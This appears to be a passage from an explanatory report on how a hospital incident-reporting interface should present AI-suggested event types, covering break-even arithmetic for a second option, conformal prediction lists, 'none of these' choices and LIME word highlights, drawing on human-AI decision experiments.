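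An s that high is unlikely. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people shown two AI answers anchored on the first and discounted the second even when it was right. Careful reading also has limits. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically that a person can reliably gain from an AI's predictions when the two tend to err in opposite directions. That may not hold for incident reports. Eight of the classifier's 31 mistakes were reports of omissions, which people may also confuse with care coordination. On such reports, a reporter who sees both options would choose correctly only about half the time.

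### When event types are missing

All the figures so far assume that every report belongs to one of the seven event types the classifier knows. In the maternity units only 72.8% did. If the classifier were equally accurate on new reports of those seven types, 1,000 reports from these units would divide as follows:

| | Seven types only | All event types |
|---|---|---|
| First option right | 754 | 549 |
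| Second option right | 95 | 69 |
| Neither right | 151 | 382 |

The highest possible accuracy from choosing between the two options falls from 85% to about 62%. The accuracy of the careful reporters, who also use the full list, falls from 80.4% to 63.9%.

The full list now matters much more than the second option. If reporters solve ten percentage points more of the reports for which both options are wrong, they get 38 more right in every 1,000. Raising s by ten points adds only seven. If reporters without the interface choose the right event type 80% of the time, the careful reporters would have to solve 62% of the reports for which neither option is right, instead of 20%, to do as well with it. An interface that discourages them from opening the list could easily leave the hospital worse off. If the menu held only the seven modelled types, 272 of the 1,000 reports would get a wrong event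 type whatever the reporter did.

A team comparing classifiers should therefore count every report in the denominator, including reports of types a classifier doesn't cover. On the ward, a classifier that covers all 25 event types and has the right one among its first two for 70% of reports would be better than one with a top-2 accuracy of 85% on seven types, although it looks much worse. The second classifier would have the right type among its first two for only 62% of all reports. The gap may be larger in units where falls are common.

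### As classifiers improve

A second option can add less when the classifier is better. Take a hypothetical classifier that covers every event type and whose first option is right for 96% of reports, its second for 2% and neither for 2%. Without the full list, the break-even condition is f < 2s ÷ 96. Even if reporters pick every right second option, accuracy falls if they abandon more than about 2% of the right first options. The careful reporters from the earlier table, with their f of 5%, would reach 92.8%, more than three points below the accuracy of the first option alone. The same behaviour raised accuracy by five points with the 2024 classifier.

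Event-type classifiers may not be that accurate yet, since Krifors and colleagues reached 96.0% only on a yes-or-no question, where a second option would give the reporter no new information. But a hospital that installs an interface today should expect to change the classifier inside it.

Reporters might follow a better classifier more readily, which would lower f, but an experiment on a different task suggests that they would not follow it closely enough. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 lay people in 2024 to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person saw GPT-4o's estimate, after calibration, of the probability that the statement was true, and could search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, and always accepting the model's answer would have been right 73.3% of the time. These totals were close because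 two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had simply followed it. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed it.

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with a stronger model if people responded to each probability as they did in 2024. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, automatic acceptance would be right for 86.4% of statements, and showing people every case would lower that to 83.0%. The participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own knowledge. The researchers estimate that removing it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. If reporters are like these participants, a more accurate classifier will not by itself bring f down far enough.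 Professionals may differ, since a 2023 study of radiologists by an overlapping team found distrust of the AI and no overconfidence.

### Every report, or only the uncertain ones

The break-even point is an average, and it varies a great deal with the classifier's confidence. Here are invented figures for 1,000 reports and the same 96% classifier, with break-even values for reporters who have an s of 60% and an r of 20%:

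| Classifier's confidence | Reports | First right | Second right | Neither right | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 850 | 842 | 3 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Low | 150 | 118 | 17 | 15 | 11.2% |

If the program fills in the event type on all but the 150 uncertain reports, and careful reporters see options only on those, the total is 96.7%. This compares with 96.0% for automatic acceptance and 92.8% for asking the same reporters about every report.

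Agarwal and colleagues tested a policy of this kind with a second group of participants. Accuracy was 74.9% when the program decided the confident cases and people decided the others after seeing the AI's estimate. It was 72.3% when people decided every case after seeing the estimate. Hiding the estimate on the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%), presumably because an estimate near 50% is little help in judging whether a statement is true or false. A shortlist of two from 25 event types rules out much more, so it may still be worth showing.

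The policy depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. If the 150 reports were no different from the rest, the first option would be right for 144 of them, and the careful reporters would lower the total to 95.5%. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Using confidence to choose between its answers and those of untrained people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time and found that people gained more from those whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

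The 2024 test has a split of this sort, but a program could not use it directly because it depends on the two students' judgements of the highlighted words. The first option was right for 78 of the 93 reports with a relevant highlighted word (84%) and for 17 of the 33 without one (52%). If the second option were right for the same share of mistakes in both groups, the careful reporters' break-even f would be about 7% for reports with a relevant word and 33% for those without. A reporter who sees only irrelevant words in green therefore has good reason to consider the second option and the full list.

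Showing options on every report makes sense for a classifier about as accurate as the 2024 one, because it makes many mistakes that reporters can correct, and an f of 5% is below break-even even on the better-explained reports. Once the first option is right for well over 90% of reports, the hospital should consider filling it in when confidence is high and asking the reporter only about the rest. This is safe only if the classifier covers all the event types in use and the team has checked its confidence on recent reports. Otherwise the program may file a patient's fall under "maternal" without anyone checking.

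Some hospitals will want a person to choose every event type. For them, the alternative to showing options is having reporters choose without suggestions, so the case for showing options on every report is stronger. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who had to decide every case were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimate and 68.9% without it.

### Unequal errors and saved time

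The formula treats every wrong event type as equally bad, but misfiling a faulty pump may leave it in use, while confusing an omission with a coordination problem mostly makes the counts less accurate. If a mistake that the second option repairs would have done w times as much harm as one that reporters introduce, the condition without the full list becomes f < 12sw ÷ 95. With an s of 50% and a w of 3, reporters can abandon 19% of the right first options before the harm outweighs the benefit, instead of 6%. If the repaired mistakes are the less harmful ones, w is below 1 and the limit falls in proportion.

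The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Krifors and colleagues' model disagreed with the pharmacists on eight reports. Only the model classified five of them as medication errors, and only the pharmacists classified the other three that way. A report of the first kind wastes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, but one of the second kind may never be seen by anyone in the pharmacy.

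A display can also be worth having because it saves time. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, 2025) tested a tool that suggests five to seven diagnosis codes for a hospital discharge summary. Fifteen coders in Norway and Sweden each coded ten long and ten short summaries, one set with the tool and the other without. Median coding time was 46% lower with the tool on the long summaries, but not significantly different on the short ones. Accuracy was higher with the tool on both the long summaries (67% against 62%) and the short ones (70% against 60%), but either difference could be due to chance.

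The time saving is less certain than it looks. Six coders used the tool on the long summaries and the other nine used it on the short ones. The six had the lower median time on both sets, so they may simply have been faster workers. A reporter also has less to gain than a coder, because the reporter has just written the narrative and only needs to search a list of event types.

Still, small time savings can justify the display. If it saves each reporter 20 seconds and an analyst needs three minutes to correct a wrong event type, staff time breaks even when the display adds one wrong event type for every nine reports, a drop in accuracy of 11 percentage points. This holds only if the analyst finds every added mistake, because missed ones stay in the hospital's counts.

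## Choosing how many options to show

An interface can show one option, a fixed two or three, or a list that grows when the classifier is unsure. One option is the quickest to read, but if it is wrong, the reporter has to search the full list of event types. Each extra option makes the right event type more likely to appear, but also gives the reporter one more wrong answer to pick. No known experiment has compared these displays on incident reports. The nearest evidence comes from quiz questions, photographs and short texts.

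### Two answers with explanations

Xu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the two-option interface. Their questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deceptive AI assistants. To test suggestions, they picked 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had low confidence. They used 69 for tuning and report results for the other 122.

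The researchers asked the model for its two likeliest answers to each question, with a brief explanation of each, and showed both to 46 lay people recruited online. Participants could search the web and could give a different answer. Three people answered each question. A separate group of 420 people had answered the full set of questions without suggestions.

| Model's own answer | Questions | People unaided | People with two suggestions | Gain (points) |
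|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 |

The model's own answer, the one it gave most often in 20 attempts, was right for 37.7% of the questions, so people with suggestions beat the model by only two responses out of 366. When the researchers took the majority answer of the three people for each question, the suggestions raised accuracy only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

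The 17.4-point gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but the 5.3-point gain could be (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7). Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right, and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for those who rejected both. However, the 12-point difference between the two gains is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the experiment does not firmly establish that suggestions help less when the model is wrong.

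The 22% probably includes some cases where the second suggestion helped. When the model's usual answer was wrong, any correct suggestion had to be a different answer. People picked a correct suggestion of this kind in about 31 of 228 responses, although some of them would have found the answer anyway.

The appendix sorts 77 of the questions by how the majority of assisted people answered. One of the suggestions was right for 44 of them, and the majority picked it for 24 and missed it for 20. Neither suggestion was right for the other 33. The majority still found the right answer for 18 of these, but for the other 15 the suggestions led people away from an answer the unaided majority had got right.

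The evidence that people favour the first suggestion comes from the 20 questions they missed. In two of the datasets, which supplied seven of the 20, the right answer was often the second suggestion. Seven questions are very few, and no group saw the suggestions in reverse order, so people may have chosen the first one because its explanation was more convincing rather than because it came first.

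Suggestions raised accuracy on questions about long stories from 35% to 54%. According to Xu and colleagues, a suggested answer gave readers something specific to look for in the text. An analyst reading someone else's long narrative might benefit in the same way, and probably more than the reporter who wrote it.

The experiment can't show what the second option adds, because no group saw only one option. The overall gain of 9.9 points could have come from the first option, the explanations or the second option. A one-option group of about 46 people would have helped considerably to separate these effects, and a hospital that tests its own interface should include one.

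### How conformal prediction sets the length

A fixed list of two is too long when the classifier is almost certain and may be too short when it is not. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the length for each report. The team first decides how often the list may miss the right event type, for example 10% of the time. It then needs labelled reports that played no part in training the classifier. With 99 such reports, the procedure has three steps:

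1. Calculate a score for each labelled report by subtracting the probability that the classifier gave to the right event type from 1. If the right type got 70%, the score is 0.30. If it got 5%, the score is 0.95.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90, rounded up when it is not a whole number.
3. For a new report, score every event type in the same way (1 minus its probability) and list each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

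Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. The list then includes every event type with a probability of at least 20%. Here are four invented reports:

| Report | Highest probabilities | Options listed |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled blood sample | 94%, 3%, 1% | 1 |
| Broken infusion pump | 46%, 31%, 11% | 2 |
| Confused handover | 34%, 27%, 22% | 3 |
| Unusual event | 18%, 17%, 15% | 0 |

Choosing the 90th score gives the list a 90% chance of including the new report's right event type, provided the report comes from the same stream as the 99 old ones. The right type's score, though still unknown, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the right type is on the list.

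This argument does not require calibrated probabilities. A poor classifier still meets the 10% limit, but with longer lists. A stricter limit also lengthens the lists. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, so the lists include event types with lower probabilities.

The average length of a classifier's lists at a fixed error rate is a useful measure of how much information it has about the right category. Zhang and Bates (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that when a classifier receives extra information, the drop in average list length stays between two measures of the information gained, apart from errors due to the sample and the model. A team could use this to decide whether to give the classifier the form's contributing-factors field as well as the narrative. If the lists get clearly shorter at the same error rate, the field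 is worth including.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many reports and many possible calibration samples, but a team has only one sample. If that sample has 99 reports, the true share of lists that contain the right event type will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 999 reports, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

The average is also a poor guide to the report on the screen. No method can guarantee 90% for each individual case without assumptions about the data, yet even researchers have described these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. The lists may miss the right event type far more often for short, vague narratives than for clear ones and still include it 90% of the time on average.

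The guarantee fails if new reports differ from the calibration reports, as they may after a change to the form or a move to another hospital. It also fails, less obviously, when the classifier does not cover every event type. In the 2024 maternity data, 27% of the reports were of types that Chen and colleagues' classifier could not predict. Each of these reports would get a score of 1, because the classifier gives the right type no probability. About 27 of 99 calibration reports would have this score, so the 90th smallest score would also be 1. Every list would then contain all seven event types, and 27% of the lists would still lack the right one. If the team left those reports out of the calibration sample, the lists would look sensible but would contain the right type for only about 66% of all reports (0.90 × 0.728).

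Lists of likely categories can often leave out a rare event type even when the classifier covers it. If a type accounts for 3% of reports, every list that should include it could omit it, and the lists would still be right for 90% of reports overall if they were right for 93% of the rest. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured this problem with photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. With an average target of 90%, the lists were short, averaging 1.57 names, but for 421 species they contained the right name less than half the time.

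One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each category. With separate thresholds, no species fell below 50%, but the average list had 780 names. The lists are this long because a 90% threshold needs at least nine labelled examples of a category. With fewer, the procedure can only meet its guarantee by putting the category on every list. If a hospital had fewer than nine labelled reports for each of several event types, all of those types would appear on every screen.

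Ding and colleagues propose a remedy that lengthens the lists less. It divides each probability by the category's share of all cases before applying the threshold. On the plant photographs, this cut the number of badly served species from 421 to 180 and raised the average length only to 2.57. For the broken pump, "medication related" has a probability of 46% and makes up 14.3% of the 2024 test reports, so its score is 3.2. "Equipment or devices" has a probability of 31% but makes up only 8.7% of the reports, so its score is 3.6 and it now ranks higher. The team can also multiply the score by a weight for event types it especially wants to catch, perhaps equipment failures. When the researchers did this for 33 threatened species, coverage of those species improved, with slightly longer lists and no visible loss for the other species.

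### Fixed and variable lists in trials

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose better from lists of varying length, with 450 people in their main trial. They randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help: none, a list of exactly three labels or a conformal list. They matched the error rate of the conformal lists to that of the lists of three, so any advantage of the conformal lists could not come from containing the right answer more often.

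| Task | Labels to choose from | Model's first answer right | Average conformal list | Effect size, conformal against three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On the emotion task, an effect of 0.4 meant people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. All three differences were statistically significant. People did better with lists of three than with no help on two tasks, but not clearly better on the photographs. Neither kind of list consistently saved time.

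On the emotion comments and the names, however, the model alone did better than the people it was helping. Its first answer was right for 67.2% of the emotion comments, about eight points higher than the accuracy of people with conformal lists. People did better than the model only on the briefly shown photographs, and they did so even without help. A better list therefore does not prove complementarity.

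Most of the benefit came from lists with a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues kept the same model but used a less efficient procedure, which raised the average list length from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had only one label. In another follow-up, on the photographs, switching from a weaker model to a stronger one helped people with conformal lists much more than people with fixed lists of three, because the stronger model's conformal lists shrank to one label more often. A hospital that expects to upgrade its classifier therefore has a reason to prefer variable-length lists, which can get shorter without a redesign.

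The trial differs from the incident-report interface in two ways that limit how far its results apply. Participants saw neither the model's ranking nor its percentages, so the length of the list was their only clue to the model's confidence. Reporters would see both, and may learn less from the length. Participants also found out after each answer whether they were right, which helped them learn how far to trust the lists, but reporters seldom get that feedback.

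In the trial, the model was often wrong about bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and on these categories, people with conformal lists tended to do worse than people without help. The 2024 classifier missed most of the omission reports in its test, so its lists could also make people worse at classifying those reports.

Results were more mixed with a much larger set of labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people choose among 1,000 labels for photographs. The researchers compared giving people no help, one label, ten labels or a conformal list. On ordinary photographs, accuracy with the conformal lists was equal to or lower than with the fixed displays of one or ten labels. The conformal lists had some advantage on photographs distorted with effects such as blur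 or snow, especially when the lists were short.

The conformal lists probably had an advantage on distorted photographs because they contained the right label more often. On the hardest photographs, the first label was right for 1 in 10, and the top ten labels included the right one for 2 in 10. The conformal lists included it for 9 in 10, but had 91 labels on average. A list of event types can't exceed 25, but even a list of ten would be little better than the full menu. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to keep their display, and the offers were about the same for each kind, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which display works best.

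*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) varied the number of AI advisers instead of the number of answers. In the experiment, 260 people received advice from one, three or five simple models, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted someone's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date, answering once before seeing the advice and once after. Three advisers led to better final answers than one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but not clearly on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

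Seeing advisers disagree seemed to help people keep a correct initial answer. On the income task, they kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% when two were wrong and one disagreed. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Showing a second option with a substantial percentage might also make reporters less likely to abandon a correct first answer. The comparison is loose, though, because each task had only two possible answers. A dissenting adviser could cast doubt on the majority but could not suggest an answer the participant had not already considered.

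### What a person should do with a list

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody has defined the best way to use a conformal list. The list guarantees an average error rate but doesn't show which of its options is more likely. People in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described at least two approaches. Some chose a label first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others used the list to narrow their options.

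These approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose a reporter thinks the pump incident is 40% likely to belong under "equipment or devices", 40% under "care coordination or communication" and 20% under "medication related". The list shows medication and equipment, with an error rate of 10%. A reporter who checks their judgement against the list keeps the two-to-one preference for equipment over medication and splits 90% between them, giving 60% for equipment, 30% for medication and 10% for care coordination. A reporter who only uses the list to narrow the choice may give both options 50%. A cautious reporter may ignore likelihood and choose equipment because leaving a broken pump in use would be the worst outcome.

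Calibrated percentages have a clearer use, at least for someone with no information beyond the classifier's, who should choose the option with the highest percentage if all errors are equally bad. A reporter usually knows more than the narrative contains, so the percentages are only part of the evidence, but they show how strongly the classifier favours one option over another. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) partly answers the objection by deriving a best rule from the coverage guarantee alone, assuming the least favourable circumstances that the guarantee allows. This suits decisions where the worst case matters most, but a reporter normally just wants the event type that fits best. The incident-report interface should keep the ranking and checked percentages on the screen, whatever method sets the length of the list.

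### Letting reporters choose "neither"

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against letting people choose labels outside the list. Its 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about photographs with 16 possible labels. They were more accurate when they had to choose from the conformal list than when the instructions encouraged them to do so but let them pick any label.

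This result depends on how often the list contains the right answer. Suppose that people who are free to leave wrongly abandon 5% of the lists from which they would otherwise have picked the right answer, and find the right answer for 20% of the cases where the list lacks it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that they always pick the right answer if they stay on a list that contains it. The effect of freedom on 100 cases is then:

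| Lists with the right answer | Lost by leaving | Gained by leaving | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 4.75 | 1.0 | −3.75 |
| 62 of 100 | 3.1 | 7.6 | +4.5 |

The second row corresponds to the 2024 classifier's two options across all the maternity reports. If reporters had to choose one of the two, they would misclassify the 38% of reports whose correct category is not shown, whatever they knew. Even Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest letting people choose from all the labels when a conformal list is empty.

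A hospital can estimate the harm from a forced choice before building anything. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. They assume that someone who can find the right answer among all the labels can also find it on a shorter list that includes it. Harm then occurs only when the list lacks the answer, so it can be estimated from choices that people made without help. The 2024 classifier's two options omit the right category for 38% of reports. If unaided reporters would get 80% of those reports right, forcing them to choose between the two options would harm about 30 reports in 100 (0.38 × 0.80). Straitouri and colleagues also found that the lists with the best accuracy are not the least harmful, so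 a team has to decide how much harm it will accept.

An option to reject the suggestions only helps if people use it when the suggestions are wrong. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the lists contained the right answer, and those with conformal lists chose from them almost exactly that often (95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, against stated rates of 94%, 92% and 98%). On the emotion task, however, they chose the right label only 59% of the time. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who rejected both suggestions when the model was wrong were right only 29% of the time. Reporters may do better because they saw the incident, but they also need a full list of categories with clear definitions once they reject the suggestions.

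### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours a list that varies between one and two options over a fixed length. Conformal prediction can set the length if the classifier covers every event type and the hospital wants a stated error rate. Otherwise, a team can compare what a second option would gain and lose on each report. In the earlier calculation, a second option raised careful reporters' success by 40 points on reports where it was right. Suppose it also led them to abandon another 5% of the right first options. It is then worth showing when:

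0.40 × second option's percentage > 0.05 × first option's percentage

The second option should appear when it is at least one-eighth as likely as the first. For the pump report, 31% is well above one-eighth of 46%, so the interface shows both options. For the blood sample, 3% is far below one-eighth of 94%, so it shows only the first. The one-eighth ratio assumes that showing a second option loses 5% of the right first options, and a hospital should replace that figure with one from its own test. If the loss is 10%, the ratio rises to one-quarter. The rule also needs calibrated percentages.

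As calculated earlier, always showing two options would repair about as many answers as it spoiled on the 126 test reports from 2024 under these assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second option passes the one-eighth test on 60 of those reports, including 10 of the 12 where the second option is right but only 36 of the 95 where the first is right. Showing the second option only on those 60 reports would repair 4.0 answers and spoil 1.8, a net gain of 2.2.

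None of these trials compared two options with three, so a third option should have to pass a similar test. In the pump example, "care coordination or communication" has 11%, just above one-eighth of the first two options' combined 77%. That margin is too small to justify showing it. A third option makes more sense for reports like the confused handover, where the top three have 34%, 27% and 22%. If even the top three together have less than a 50% chance of including the right event type, the interface should open the full list without suggestions.

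Every screen with suggestions should also have a "none of these" choice, in the same place and at the same size as the options. Choosing it should open the hospital's full list of event types with their definitions, without asking the reporter for a justification. Beside the "none of these" choice, the interface can show how often the suggestions leave out the right type, for example "the right type is missing for about 4 reports in 10". The hospital can also compare this figure with what reporters choose. If the right type is missing for 38% of reports but reporters choose "none of these" for only 5%, many reporters are accepting wrong suggestions.

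## Choosing the explanation for each option

The interface has to show a reason for each option, whether it shows one or two. The reason may be highlighted words, a written rationale, or evidence such as definitions and past reports. A good explanation makes people more likely to accept right options and reject wrong ones. In experiments, many explanations make people accept wrong options more often as well as right ones.

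### How LIME picks the words

The green words in the design by Chen and colleagues come from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. It works with any classifier because it only feeds in text and records the output probabilities.

Take an invented five-word report, "The pitocin pump stopped overnight", to which the classifier gives 46% for "medication related" and 31% for "equipment or devices". LIME goes through five steps:

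1. Delete words at random to make many shortened versions of the report.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record its probability for "medication related".
3. Give each version a closeness score, which is higher the fewer words are missing.
4. Fit a linear model that estimates the probability from the words still present.
5. Highlight the words with the largest weights in that model.

Here are some of the versions, with invented probabilities:

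| Version | Medication related | Equipment or devices |
|---|---|---|
| The pitocin pump stopped overnight | 46% | 31% |
| The pump stopped overnight | 18% | 35% |
| The pitocin stopped overnight | 34% | 11% |
| The pitocin pump overnight | 48% | 22% |
| The pitocin overnight | 36% | 2% |

The linear model in step 4 has one weight per word:

estimated probability = base + sum of the weights of the words still present

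LIME chooses the base and the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum over all versions of closeness × (classifier's probability − estimated probability)²

For "medication related", the base is 7 points and the weights are +28 for "pitocin", +12 for "pump", +1 for "overnight", 0 for "the" and −2 for "stopped". The base and weights add up to 46. If the interface highlights two words, "pitocin" and "pump" turn green.

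The invented numbers fit a linear model exactly, but a real classifier's probabilities fit only roughly. Five words allow 32 versions, but a 100-word narrative allows more than 10³⁰, so LIME has to sample them randomly, and two runs on the same report can highlight different words. A team can run LIME twice and highlight only the words that both runs pick. A version like "The pitocin overnight" is also unlike anything in the training reports, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles whole sentences.

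A different explanation method may pick different words. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) applied two explanation methods to four classifiers that rated the seriousness of Swedish adverse event reports. All four appeared to have learned the relevant concepts, but the order of importance of those concepts varied with the classifier and the explanation method.

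Users may not mind such differences. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses two explanations of the same alert. The explanations gave different vital signs as the main reason, or the same signs in a different order. The clinicians were not greatly concerned as long as the alert was accurate. Both example alerts were accurate, though, and a reporter does not know in advance whether an option is right.

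### Words that separate the two options

Because the 2024 design highlights words only for the predicted event type, "pump" turns green in the example as a reason for "medication related", although the word raises the probability of "equipment or devices" even more. Comparing the weights for both options shows which words favour one over the other:

| Word | Weight for medication | Weight for equipment | Difference |
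|---|---|---|---|
| pitocin | +28 | −4 | +32 |
| pump | +12 | +20 | −8 |
| stopped | −2 | +9 | −11 |
| overnight | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME can produce the last column directly if, in step 2, the program records the first option's probability minus the second's for each version, instead of a single probability. The difference is 15 points (46 − 31) for the full report and −17 without "pitocin". Words with positive weights favour the first option, and those with negative weights favour the second. Subtracting one column from the other gives the same weights, but only if both fits use the same versions and keep the same words.

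The interface can then show "pitocin" in the colour of the "medication related" option, and "pump" and "stopped" in the colour of "equipment or devices". The reporter sees that the first option is based on the name of a drug and the second on what went wrong.

Subtracting one probability from the other can mislead when a third event type is involved. Suppose that deleting a word cuts the two options' probabilities from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%. The difference shrinks by 10 points, so the word seems to favour the first option, even though that option remains twice as likely as the second. Recording the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues' support vector machine already has a boundary for every pair of event types, so LIME can instead explain the score for the boundary between the two options.

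Other methods serve the same purpose. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) takes the classifier's internal representation of a text and keeps only the part that distinguishes the predicted label from one alternative. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the user marks the words that seem to support the alternative, and the program finds the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. If a reporter marks "pump stopped", the classifier in the example would predict "equipment or devices" from those words alone, and adding "pitocin" would change the prediction back to "medication related".

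Contrasting highlights may often resemble ordinary ones. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds on four sets of English texts, using three types of model and three explanation methods, and found that they agreed closely. People who were asked to mark the words supporting each kind of reason in 100 short biographies also chose similar words for both. The contrast should matter most when a word supports both options, as "pump" does here. A team can measure how often the contrast matters by computing both kinds of highlight for its labelled reports.

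The classifier's second option is also not always the event type the reporter has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably give. The 628 participants chose exercises for people. Those who saw these contrasts later made better choices without help than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their assisted choices were no less accurate. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative taught people less, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the experiment covered only short-term learning. A hospital can predict reporters' mistakes from the table of event types that its analysts confused when they labelled the sample twice. If reporters often file omissions under "care coordination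 or communication", the interface can explain how the two differ even when the classifier ranks something else second.

### Irrelevant highlights as a warning

Highlights can also help identify doubtful predictions. In the 2024 test, the first option was right for 84% of the reports with a relevant highlighted word, but for only 52% of the 33 reports without one. Despite the small numbers, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

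Suppose the interface warned the reporter about those 33 reports:

| | First option wrong | First option right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 17 |
| No warning | 15 | 78 |

The warning would catch 16 of the 31 errors, while warnings on 33 reports picked at random would catch about eight. It would also prompt roughly one unnecessary check for every error caught, which is reasonable if a check means glancing at the full list of event types.

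The 15 errors without a warning are more troubling because each comes with at least one sensible-looking word. The real pump report is an error of this kind, since "pitocin" is clearly relevant to medication. Correct predictions can also come with unconvincing words. Chen and colleagues show a report that the classifier correctly assigned to "equipment or devices" based on "our", "handle" and "or".

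Before launch, a team can also check which words most often influence the classifier across reports of each event type, and treat filler words among them as a sign that it has not learned the type well. For "laboratory test", on which the classifier was very accurate, the five most common influential words were "specimen", "lab", "labels", "collection" and "results". For omissions, on which it performed worst, the five included "was" and "till".

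On the ward, someone or something has to judge whether the highlighted words are relevant as each report comes in. Reporters could do this themselves, but a reporter inclined to accept an option may also find a reason to accept the words highlighted for it. A program could instead compare the words with a list that analysts have approved for each event type. The number of highlighted words must then stay fixed, because highlighting more words makes a chance match more likely.

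The classifier's own percentage may work just as well. Chen and colleagues do not report how many errors were among the 33 reports with the lowest percentages. A team should make this comparison on its labelled reports, because the classifier already produces the percentage and using it doesn't require anyone to judge words.

### Highlights in experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations add anything to a calibrated percentage. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and collected data from about 100 per condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

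Some people worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw explanations. One group saw an explanation of the likeliest answer, and another saw explanations of the two likeliest. A third group saw an adaptive version, which explained one answer when the AI's confidence was high and two when it was low. For the reviews, the explanations were words selected using LIME for a classifier based on RoBERTa, much as in the 2024 incident-report study. The logic questions had four possible answers, and their explanations were arguments of at most two sentences that a researcher had adapted or written.

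On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and percentage, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On every task, adding explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the answer and percentage alone, even when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the most likely answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

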